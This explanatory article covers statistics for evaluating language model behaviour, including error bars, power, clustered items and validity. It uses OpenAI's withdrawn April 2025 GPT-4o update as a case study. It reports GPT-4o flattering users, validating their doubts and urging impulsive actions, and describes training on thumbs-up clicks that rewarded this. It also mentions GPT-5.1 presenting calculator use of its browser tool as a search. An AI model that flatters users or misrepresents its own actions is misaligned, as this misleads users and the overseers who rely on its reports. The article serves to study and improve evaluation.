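# Combining benchmarks, expert judgement and human feedback to assess language model behaviour: how much data is enough

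## Three kinds of evidence and the statistics they share

A large language model is the AI system behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, and its developer changes it often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists five major updates to a single ChatGPT model, GPT-4o, in about a year. Before each release, someone has to judge whether the new version behaves better than the old one, for example by being more honest, more helpful or less inclined to flatter. One trait can improve while another gets worse. When Anthropic, the maker of Claude, compared its model Sonnet 5 with the earlier Sonnet 4.6 in June 2026, it found marked improvements in hallucination (stating invented things as fact) and sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement), but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging or moralizing.

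Developers base such judgements on three kinds of evidence, and OpenAI's review process uses all three. Automatic tests score the model's answers to stored prompts. Experienced staff talk to the model and form an opinion of it. A small number of real users get the new version, and the company looks at their votes and how they use it.

### One data point of each kind

Suppose the trait is flattery. For an automatic score, the developer collects prompts likely to elicit flattery, such as one where a user shows off a weak poem or describes a quarrel in which the user was at fault. Each prompt, or each whole conversation, is an item. Both versions of the model answer every item, a program marks the answers, and each marked answer is one data point.

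If a question has a fixed right answer, a program can score a reply by comparing it with that answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are published sets of test items with a scoring rule, and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching. Text matching can't determine whether a reply is flattering, so developers often use an LLM judge for that, a second language model that reads the reply together with written scoring instructions and returns a mark. This mark is an automatic substitute for the one a person would have given. In the same review, 17.1% of benchmarks used an LLM judge at least in part, and 13.0% used human ratings.

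The experiment in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) is a typical case. The researchers gave four chatbots accounts of personal conflicts and had GPT-4o mark each reply 0 or 1 on three habits, one of which was validating the user. The sycophancy rate for a habit is the share of 1s. A fourth habit was taking the user's side on the moral question. To measure it, the researchers presented the same conflict from each party's point of view and scored the pair of replies directly, without a judge.

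In expert reading, each data point is an observation, such as a tester's note that the new version praised a hopeless business plan. Nobody fixes the prompts or the scoring beforehand. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks". Its testers are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sessions involve "judgment and taste". An oncologist who fills in a scoring form for a set list of medical answers counts as a rater instead.

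Ratings and votes come from specialists, paid annotators or ordinary users. One data point is one person's verdict on one answer, or on two answers side by side. User votes often come from an A/B test, in which the developer randomly assigns users to the old or the new version and compares what the two groups do.

### What a data point costs

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech labelling, a human label cost about $0.083 and a label from the model GPT-5.2 about $0.001. The saving depends heavily on the model and on how much text it processes. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates a cost per example of $0.0025 for a model that researchers run themselves and $0.36 for the top commercial one. The latter is not far from the £0.41 the study paid to have three crowdworkers label an example.

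The nominal price of human labels also leaves out the cost of discarded work. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares how well people and models work out whether "they" means one person or several. Crowdworkers nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41, which raised the price of 100 usable examples to $93.33. Specialists cost much more. *Metric Match* (2026) puts an oncologist's labelling at up to $500 an hour.

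Expert reading takes up the working hours of people who are hard to replace. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) describes reading transcripts as slow and uneven in coverage, though good at catching subtle problems that automatic checks miss. Each user vote costs almost nothing to collect, but an A/B test takes days or weeks and exposes real people to a version that may be worse. Unprompted feedback comes only from the few users who choose to give it.

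Given these prices, it is unsurprising that Anthropic's developer documentation recommends many automatically graded questions over a few hand-graded ones, even if the automatic grades are slightly less informative. This is a sound way to gain precision, which is how little a result would change if the evaluation were repeated. Precision is separate from validity, which is whether the score measures the intended trait at all.

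### The quantity to estimate

An estimate needs a target quantity, which statisticians call the estimand. For the chatbot, this might be the share of all real conversations in which an ordinary person would judge that the new version flatters its user.

Leaving the target vague causes confusion. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed about which behaviours qualify. Most counted open flattery as sycophancy, but opinion was mixed on softened criticism and a deferential tone. The paper also contrasts two benchmarks that rank Google's Gemini differently. SycEval, which measures whether a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested. ELEPHANT, which measures behaviours such as emotional validation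 in personal advice, ranks it as the least. Both rankings can be correct because the benchmarks have different target quantities.

A developer must also choose whether to measure accuracy on the particular items in a benchmark or on all items like them. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy in its *New Report* (2026) on evaluation statistics. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate precisely because chance in the choice of items adds uncertainty, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A release decision depends on how the model will handle users' future prompts, so it nearly always needs generalized accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of possible items.

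Chance also affects scores because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same version may handle the same prompt well in one run and badly in the next. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for evaluation statistics, warns that two runs of a single model can produce scores further apart than the published scores of two competing models.

### Standard error and confidence interval

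Suppose the old version answers 100 randomly chosen items and 80 of the answers are good, meaning honest and free of flattery. A fresh draw of 100 items might have given 77, or 84. The standard error measures this wobble: it is the typical distance between the estimate and the value that unlimited data of the same kind would give. For a share s of good answers among n independent items, the formula is

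SE = √(s(1 − s)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points. The number of items sits under a square root, so halving the standard error takes four times as many items. To get from 4 points to 2, the developer needs 400.

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. With 80% good answers throughout, the numbers come out as follows:

| Items | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
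|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 points | 72.2% to 87.8% |
| 400 | 2 points | 76.1% to 83.9% |
| 1,600 | 1 point | 78.0% to 82.0% |
| 6,400 | 0.5 points | 79.0% to 81.0% |

The price of a data point matters so much because precision improves only with the square root of the sample size. At $0.083 a label, going from 100 human-rated answers to 400 raises the cost from about $8 to $33. If the raters are oncologists who charge $500 an hour and need ten minutes per answer, the cost rises from about $8,300 to $33,000 for the same two points of precision.

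The "95%" describes the method. If many teams repeated the study and each computed its own interval, about 95% of those intervals would contain the target quantity. Readers of published charts should check what the error bars represent, because AI companies often draw bars that extend one standard error either way. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, points out that such bars contain the true value only about 68% of the time. Doubling their length gives roughly the 95% interval.

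The formula is also a large-sample approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that it works for thousands of items but understates the uncertainty below a few hundred, so the first row of the table is a little optimistic. For example, if ten out of ten answers are good, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though so few items leave the true rate uncertain.

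The same arithmetic works for an LLM judge's marks, annotators' ratings and users' votes, provided the data points are independent random draws. It doesn't work for expert reading, because an expert who follows up whatever looks suspicious isn't drawing a random sample. The share of bad answers in the expert's notes therefore doesn't estimate the share in ordinary use.

### Comparing the two versions

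Now let the new version answer 100 items of its own and give 86 good answers. It is 6 points ahead. This gap is the effect size, the magnitude of the difference itself. (Researchers sometimes divide it by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores, so that they can compare effects across different scales.)

The standard error is 4 points for the old version's score and about 3.5 for the new version's. When the two versions are tested on separate samples, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, here 5.3 points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −4.4 to +16.4 points, so the new version could be much better or somewhat worse. Running both versions on the same items and analysing the difference item by item usually narrows the interval.

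A p-value expresses the same uncertainty as the probability of seeing a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two versions were equally good. Here it is about 0.26, so equally good versions would produce a gap of 6 points or more in roughly one study out of four. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the versions are equally good.

Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. With this threshold, a correctly built test will still produce a significant result 5% of the time when there is no difference. A developer can check this rate by comparing two samples from the same model, where any significant difference must be a false positive. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test.

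The opposite error is to miss a difference that exists. Power is the chance that a test detects a real difference of a stated size, and evaluators commonly aim for 80%. If the true rates are 80% and 86%, the study with 100 items per version has a power of about 20%, so about four out of five such studies would miss the difference. With 1,000 items per version, the power is about 95%. Any three of sample size, power, false-positive rate and effect size determine the fourth.

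A small sample can be enough when the effect being measured is large. Anthropic advises teams starting to build an AI agent to begin with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures, because early changes tend to have large effects. A mature chatbot needs far more, because each version differs from the last by only a few points. Many published comparisons don't show whether a difference could be due to chance. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

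### Significant, important, and "no difference"

With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant, including ones too small for a user to notice. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for two successive models on an automated audit that scores sycophancy from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60, over roughly 4,000 investigations each. The published averages have no uncertainty intervals.

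The gap of 0.17 is unlikely to be due to chance. The average scores are so close to the bottom of the scale that individual scores can't vary much. If the investigations are independent, the standard error of the difference is therefore at most about 0.05, and the gap is more than three times that. It is much less clear whether the gap matters in practice. The audit score is not a percentage of everyday conversations, so it can't be used to calculate how many fewer flattering replies users received. A developer has to decide what size of change would matter, preferably before seeing the data.

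The reverse mistake is to read "no significant difference" as "no difference". In an invented example from Miller, one model scores 3.1 points lower than another on a 164-item coding test, with a 95% interval from −7.2 to +1.0. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but the data are also compatible with a deficit of 7 points, which most developers would want to know about.

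To claim that the new version flatters no more than the old, a developer needs a different procedure. It sets in advance the largest difference it considers negligible, say 3 points either way, and claims equivalence only if the whole confidence interval falls inside those bounds. If both versions give 80% good answers, the 95% interval fits only with about 1,400 separate items per version, even when the observed gap is exactly zero.

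## Precision and validity in the GPT-4o update of April 2025

The 1,400 items in that last calculation buy precision, but no number of items makes a score valid if it measures the wrong thing. Suppose that a measure, even with unlimited data, would settle at a distance b from the target quantity. Statisticians call b the bias. The typical error of an estimate (its root mean squared error) is then

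√(b² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error. More data of the same kind shrinks SE and leaves b where it was.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well on most of its checks, then withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The company then published an unusually detailed account of its review.

### How the update passed review

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI found that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

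The problem came partly from training. OpenAI refines its models by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

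In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) guesses at the mechanism from outside OpenAI. He suspects that the company trained a separate model to predict the clicks, and that this reward was easier to raise than the others during GPT-4o's training.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Stored prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good, including on behaviour, but no launch test tracked sycophancy |
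| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | No specific result published |
| Expert testing | Unscripted conversations with the model | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off; some worried about tone and style |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

The update scored well and test users liked it, but a few experts had a bad feeling about it. OpenAI launched it anyway, citing the users' response, and later said this was the wrong decision.

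Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a syndicated New York Times investigation, later cited four employees who said that users in the A/B test preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the same investigation, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had specifically found HH too sycophantic. OpenAI maintains that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing. The public record doesn't settle whether staff named the problem or expressed only a vague unease, but a specific warning would make the decision to overrule them harder to defend.

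By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring usage and feedback, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour fell short. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder reports that the restored version also had sycophancy problems. An A/B test can't reveal a fault that both versions share, because it only measures how they differ.

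OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its review and to explicitly approve the behaviour of each new version. It would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try a model and comment on it before release, and fuller release notes that list known limitations.

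### Would a larger A/B test have caught it?

OpenAI decided to launch the update partly because it assumed that good offline scores meant good behaviour. That assumption holds only for behaviours the test items cover. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so using ten times as many items of the existing kinds would have made its other measurements more precise but still left sycophancy unmeasured.

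The more important premise was that the new version was better for users because they liked it. They probably did like it, but a larger A/B test would only have confirmed that, not shown whether the new version was better for them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new version serves people better in only 45% of comparisons but wins 55% of the votes through flattery, a bias of 10 points. Increasing the number of votes from 100 to 10,000 cuts the standard error from about 5 points to 0.5, but the typical error, which includes the bias, falls only from 11.2 points to 10.0. The 95% confidence interval also becomes more misleading. With 100 votes, it is wide enough to contain the true 45% about half the time, but with 10,000 votes it runs from roughly 54% to 56% and almost never contains the true value.

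The launch could be seen as a much larger test that exposed the problem in three days, but it also produced a different kind of evidence. Lambert describes a huge public backlash, and people who complain in public can describe what is wrong, which a count of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can't show. OpenAI says it was watching early usage, internal signals and user feedback, but doesn't say which of them was decisive. A wider release makes it more likely that somebody notices a fault and describes it, but a count of likes from more users still doesn't measure sycophancy.

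The A/B test had a further weakness. Its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had also become a training reward. Training a model to earn thumbs-up will tend to improve its results in a test that counts them, whether or not the model has become more useful.

The random assignment of users to versions was still sound, but OpenAI lacked the right outcome to compare between the groups. If it had drawn a random sample of replies from each group and marked them for sycophancy, the same experiment could have detected the problem, and the number of replies would then have mattered a great deal.

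In its first statement, OpenAI proposed another remedy. It blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is closer to what a developer should want to know, but it needs a carefully chosen measure. If the Times report is right, people returned more often to the sycophantic version, so a count of return visits would also have favoured it.

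### The testers could have been wrong

In a blog post of 2 May 2025, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI's biggest mistake seemed to be trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers' "vibe checks". His view comes close to saying that OpenAI should simply have obeyed its testers.

But a rule of always blocking an update when testers feel uneasy would block good updates too. Suppose a company prepares 20 updates, of which 2 are bad, and its testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones. The rule would block, on average, 1.6 bad updates and 5.4 good ones, so more than three quarters of the blocked updates would have been fine. These rates are invented because OpenAI hasn't published the real ones. The GPT-4o update is a single case, and it became famous because the testers turned out to be right, while companies rarely write post-mortems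 about updates that felt slightly off but caused no trouble.

Lambert is torn between trusting data and trusting qualitative judgement. He thinks OpenAI relied too heavily on its data, and he quotes Jeff Bezos's remark that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, because the company is usually measuring the wrong thing. But he also thinks qualitative judgement is risky to rely on, because slightly odd models are common in AI development, it is hard to identify what is wrong with them, and testers can convince themselves either way. He wonders whether the withdrawn version was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, a favourable average could have been accurate while hiding a serious fault in those conversations.

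Jessica Hullman takes a more sceptical view in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. She grants that experts may pick up subtle shifts in behaviour better than benchmarks or crowds do, but doubts that their judgements are stable or that developers can learn much from them about the actual risk of an update. People's sense of what is appropriate will vary between individuals and shift as they learn what the models can do. She suggests that some of the noise in evaluation may be unavoidable because the targets are poorly defined.

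Hullman's objection is more fundamental than the others. If nobody has settled what counts as sycophancy, the bias b has no definite value, and neither better experts nor more users can reduce it. She is right that this limits how much a vague impression can prove. It is a weaker excuse here, because OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec that the model should not be sycophantic, and was already researching mirroring and emotional reliance, though it hadn't yet built that research into its launch process. A vague warning from experienced testers was a good reason to create a new test, even if it couldn't support a final verdict, and OpenAI had at least some of the materials to do so. The later discussion of release decisions covers how developers should handle such conflicts in general.

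### Evidence that a test is valid

A developer can compute a standard error from the test scores alone, but needs other evidence to establish validity. Sycophancy is what social scientists call a construct, an abstract trait that cannot be measured directly the way height can. A test has construct validity if its scores support claims about the trait it is meant to measure.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic checks. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same trait agree to some degree. Discriminant validity means that the tests distinguish that trait from others. For sycophancy, two good tests should rank models in a similar order, and neither should merely measure how warm or polite a model is. The two benchmarks that placed Gemini at opposite ends of their rankings lack convergent validity if they are treated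 as measures of a single trait, which is a good reason not to treat them that way.

Bean and colleagues looked for this sort of evidence in their benchmark review, for which 29 experts coded the papers. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Benchmarks for alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend) often had this problem, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and the reviewers counted fairly loose evidence, such as an argument that the design better captured what users want. About a third (35.2%) compared the benchmark with others for similar traits, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

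Only 16.0% of the papers use statistics to compare results, so papers in this literature are more likely to argue that their benchmark is valid than to report error bars. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review covers papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, so its findings may not apply well to companies' internal tests.

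Two of the review's examples show how validity can fail. AIME, a mathematics competition also used as a benchmark, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore doesn't predict how well a model will handle large numbers, however many AIME problems it solves. The reviewers judge GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, to be a generally valid test of maths at that level, but they want more justification for treating it as a test of reasoning in general.

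Validity depends on both the test and the claim it is used to support. OpenAI's A/B test was a reasonable measure of whether users liked the new GPT-4o in the short term, but not of whether it was good for them.

### How OpenAI has measured sycophancy since

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with GPT-5 that August, contains the kind of measurement that was missing in April. In an offline test, OpenAI gave the models a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could elicit a bad response, then scored the replies for sycophancy, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 0.052 and the slower reasoning version 0.040. OpenAI also measured sycophancy online, in a random sample of replies from early A/B tests. It was less common in the fast version of GPT-5 than in GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paid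 users.

The offline drop from 0.145 to 0.052 is a reduction of 64%, close to the online figures. This agreement is modest evidence of convergent validity, since the prompts came from different sources. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had explained how it scored the replies in each case, because a grader used for both could make the same mistakes in both. The section on sycophancy gives neither sample sizes nor confidence intervals.

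OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a training reward for GPT-5, which also raises a problem similar to the thumbs-up problem. If the judge that produces the score fails to detect a subtle form of flattery, training can leave that form in place or even encourage it, and a test that uses the same judge will fail to detect it too. The card doesn't make clear whether the training score and the published test were separate.

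Soon after launching GPT-5, OpenAI made it warmer by adding phrases such as "Good question". It announced that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* points out that the company didn't explain how praising a user's input differs from sycophancy. OpenAI also gave no figures with the announcement, so outsiders can't tell how large a rise the tests could have missed.

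OpenAI's later reports concentrate on narrower and more dangerous behaviours. In October 2025 OpenAI introduced new test sets and reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. By November its standard checks included mental health and emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports on both but gives no sycophancy score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that August's ChatGPT models, don't give one either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, has sections on hallucination and deception but none on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally, as it promised, but outsiders can't follow the trend from these cards.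 Emotional reliance is only a partial substitute, because a model can praise a bad business plan without making anyone dependent on it.

The newer cards report uncertainty better. The GPT-5.5 Instant card marks which changes in its main content tests are statistically significant, using a paired test that compares two models on the same prompts. In the GPT-5.1 addendum, OpenAI warns that its online measurements have "wide error bars" because the A/B tests are fairly small and the bad responses are extremely rare.

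Offline and online results have also continued to disagree. The reasoning version of GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than its predecessor on the offline test of emotional reliance but better in the online measurement, with high statistical confidence. According to OpenAI, the offline conversations are close to a worst case, often very long and seeded with bad replies from earlier models, while the online figures describe ordinary use. Both results can be valid, each for the quantity it is meant to estimate.

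In August 2026 OpenAI faced a choice similar to that of April 2025. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% for the previous ChatGPT model to 90.1% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. Online experiments showed no increase in undesirable replies, and OpenAI released the model, saying it would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy. These experiments were much better evidence than the GPT-4o votes because they measured the behaviour at issue rather than whether users were pleased. But such replies are rare, so finding no increase is reassuring only if the experiments were large, and the card doesn't give their size.

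OpenAI has also begun to check its forecasts against what happens after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) takes real conversations with an older model, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and an LLM judge counts the known kinds. The audit is relevant to the gap in April 2025 because nobody has to think of the right test beforehand. Run in retrospect, it would have caught GPT-5.1's new habit of using its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

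The simulation's forecasts were more useful than those from OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts. Among types of prohibited content whose real frequency changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7. However, none of the 20 tracked categories is called sycophancy. Williams and colleagues also underestimated emotional reliance in GPT-5.4, forecasting 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies but later finding 32.1.

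Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Even with only 100,000 independent replies on each side, the standard error of the gap would be about 6.5 cases, less than a third of its size. The researchers trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the live product, which a larger sample of old conversations would not remove.

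## Error bars and sample sizes for automatic benchmarks

How many items an automatic test needs is a separate question from how realistic the items are, and it has a fairly complete answer. Miller, who works at Anthropic, set out most of that answer in 2024, using methods from older experimental sciences. He treats the items as a sample from a larger population. For a flattery test, that population might be every conversation in which a user could seek praise.

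### Two sources of chance in a score

Miller writes a model's score on item i as

s_i = x_i + ε_i

Here x_i is the average score the model would get if it answered the item an unlimited number of times, and ε_i is the random amount by which one answer's score differs from that average. Suppose a prompt contains a weak poem and the model flatters the poet in 30% of its replies. If an honest reply scores 1 and a flattering one scores 0, x_i is 0.7, although any single reply scores 0 or 1.

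The variance of the scores (the square of their standard deviation) has two parts that add up:

Var(s) = Var(x) + σ²

Var(x) measures how much the items differ in difficulty for this model, and σ² is the variance due to randomness in the model's answers, averaged over the items. The standard error of the average score over n items is √(Var(s)/n). For scores of 0 and 1, this gives nearly the same result as the formula for a proportion. For graded scores, the analyst has to use the actual variance of the scores. Miller found that the Llama 3 technical report used the formula for a proportion for graded scores too, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

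A developer can lower answer luck by having the model answer each item K times and averaging the scores, which reduces σ² to σ²/K. In Miller's example, scores are 0 or 1 and the items' difficulties are spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Var(x) is then 1/12 and σ² is 1/6, so two thirds of the variance is answer luck. Two answers per item cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of items takes as many answers as setting K = 2 but halves the variance, so adding items is better unless new ones are hard to write.

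The analyst should average the K answers to each item and compute the standard error from those averages, because answers to the same item are not independent data points. If the model answers in a single word or symbol, as in a multiple-choice test, the analyst can instead use the probability the model assigns to the correct choice, which removes the random variation from sampling answers.

Miller advises against trying to remove the luck by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. On a true/false test with difficulties spread evenly as before, a model at zero temperature always gives its more likely answer, so every x_i becomes 0 or 1 and Var(x) rises from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance at the normal temperature with one answer per question, so the developer gains nothing, and repeating the questions no longer helps. Lowering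 the temperature can also shift the average score, which goes from 67% to 75% in another of Miller's examples, and users will talk to the model at its normal temperature.

### Items that come in groups

The standard error formula assumes independent items, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate one problem into many languages. A model that misreads the passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences:

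SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄))

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items i and j in the same group, and s̄ is the average score. If scores within a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores within each group are identical, each group counts as a single data point.

Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column below converts his results into the number of independent items that would have been equally informative.

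| Benchmark | Items | Groups | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Worth about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 1,000 items |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 2,900 items |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 700 items |

DROP has nearly three times as many items as RACE-H but carries much less information about the model.

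Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this advice on real results. Drawing items in groups multiplies the variance of a score by what survey statisticians call the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between scores within a group. GSM-Symbolic, a maths benchmark, generates many variants of each problem from a template. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.65 points. With 10 variants from each of 10 templates, still 100 problems, it was 9.24 points. The ordinary 95% interval was almost as wide for both kinds of sample, so with 10 templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

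With Qiu's estimate of 0.74 for ρ, the design effect is 7.7, and those 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Grouping matters less in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks from 12 software projects. Its ρ is only about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two projects give about as much information as 26 randomly chosen ones. A behaviour test with ten paraphrases of each of ten quarrels is probably closer to the maths templates.

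Clustered standard errors need a fair number of groups. Qiu tried a close relative, which resamples whole groups, and its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with 10 templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one. Data from a single project can't show how much projects differ. Qiu's remedy is to estimate ρ from earlier results and widen the ordinary interval accordingly, which brought coverage on the grouped maths problems back to between 93% and 98%. (Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value.)

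Published error bars often do not seem to account for such problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing's (2026) finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If so, a nominal 95% interval covers the true value only about 57 to 76% of the time.

### Comparing two models on the same items

In the earlier example, the old version gave 80 good answers out of 100 and the new version 86, on separate items. The 95% interval for the gap ran from −4.4 to +16.4 points. Suppose instead that both versions answered the same 100 items, with these results:

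| | New version good | New version bad |
|---|---|---|
| Old version good | 76 | 4 |
| Old version bad | 10 | 10 |

The versions differ on 14 items; the new one gets 10 of them right and the old one gets the other 4. On each item the difference in score is +1, −1 or 0. The variance of these differences is d − δ², where d is the share of items on which the outcomes differ and δ is the gap. Here it is 0.14 − 0.0036 = 0.1364. The standard error is √(0.1364/100), or 3.7 points, and the interval shrinks to between −1.2 and +13.2. It still includes zero, but pairing has narrowed it about as much as doubling the number of items would have.

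Pairing helps because the same items tend to be hard for different models. In Miller's notation, it reduces the variance of the gap between models A and B by 2Cov(x_A, x_B)/n, where the covariance is positive if the two models tend to do well on the same items. He calls this reduction "free", and it requires only keeping item-level scores.

Such an analysis can change the conclusion drawn from a results table. Miller gives an invented example comparing two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, for work involving maths and code. Dreadnought leads on two of three benchmarks, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and Galleon leads on the third by 2.5. Only Galleon's lead is statistically significant, because that benchmark has 5,000 items and the others are smaller or have grouped items.

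Pairing cancels shared difficulty but not answer luck, because each model's luck is independent of the other's. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared every pair of models this way in a collection with millions of item-level results, and found that answer luck was typically the larger part of the remaining noise. Repeated answers therefore help more when a developer compares two models than when it measures one.

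### How many items to collect

Miller's formula for the number of independent items in a paired comparison is

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

The symbols have these meanings:

- α is the false-positive rate, and z_{α/2} is the matching point on the normal curve, 1.96 for a rate of 5%.
- β is the chance of missing a real difference, so power is 1 − β, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power.
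- δ is the smallest gap the developer wants to detect.
- ω² is the variance across items of x_A − x_B, the true difference between the models on an item.
- σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' answer-luck variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per item.

With scores of 0 or 1 and one answer per item, the middle bracket is simply d − δ². Suppose a pilot run suggests that two models differ in outcome on 20% of items, and the developer wants to detect a gap of 3 points:

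n = 7.85 × (0.20 − 0.0009) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,740

The models differ on about 348 of the 1,740 items, and a 3-point lead means that one wins about 200 of these and the other 148. A much smaller test would leave too few such items to distinguish the same proportional split from chance.

| Gap to detect | Outcomes differ on 15% of items | On 20% | On 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 11,800 | 15,700 | 23,500 |
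| 3 points | 1,300 | 1,740 | 2,610 |
| 10 points | 110 | 150 | 230 |

The size of the gap affects the number of items needed far more than the rate of disagreement does. Detecting a 1-point gap takes nine times as many items as detecting a 3-point gap, and few behaviour tests have the 15,700 items needed. If the test already exists, the developer can solve the formula for δ instead, which gives the minimum detectable effect. With 200 items and 20% disagreement, this effect is about 9 points.

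The number of items needed also depends on how many answers each model gives per item and whether the items come in groups. Suppose half of the variance in the 3-point example comes from random variation between a model's answers to the same item. With five answers per item, the developer needs about 1,050 items instead of 1,740, but each model has to give about 5,200 answers. This is worthwhile if an expert has to write every item, but not if items are plentiful. If the items come in groups of ten, and the differences between the models have a correlation of 0.1 within a group, the design effect is 1.9 and the number of items needed rises from 1,740 to about 3,300.

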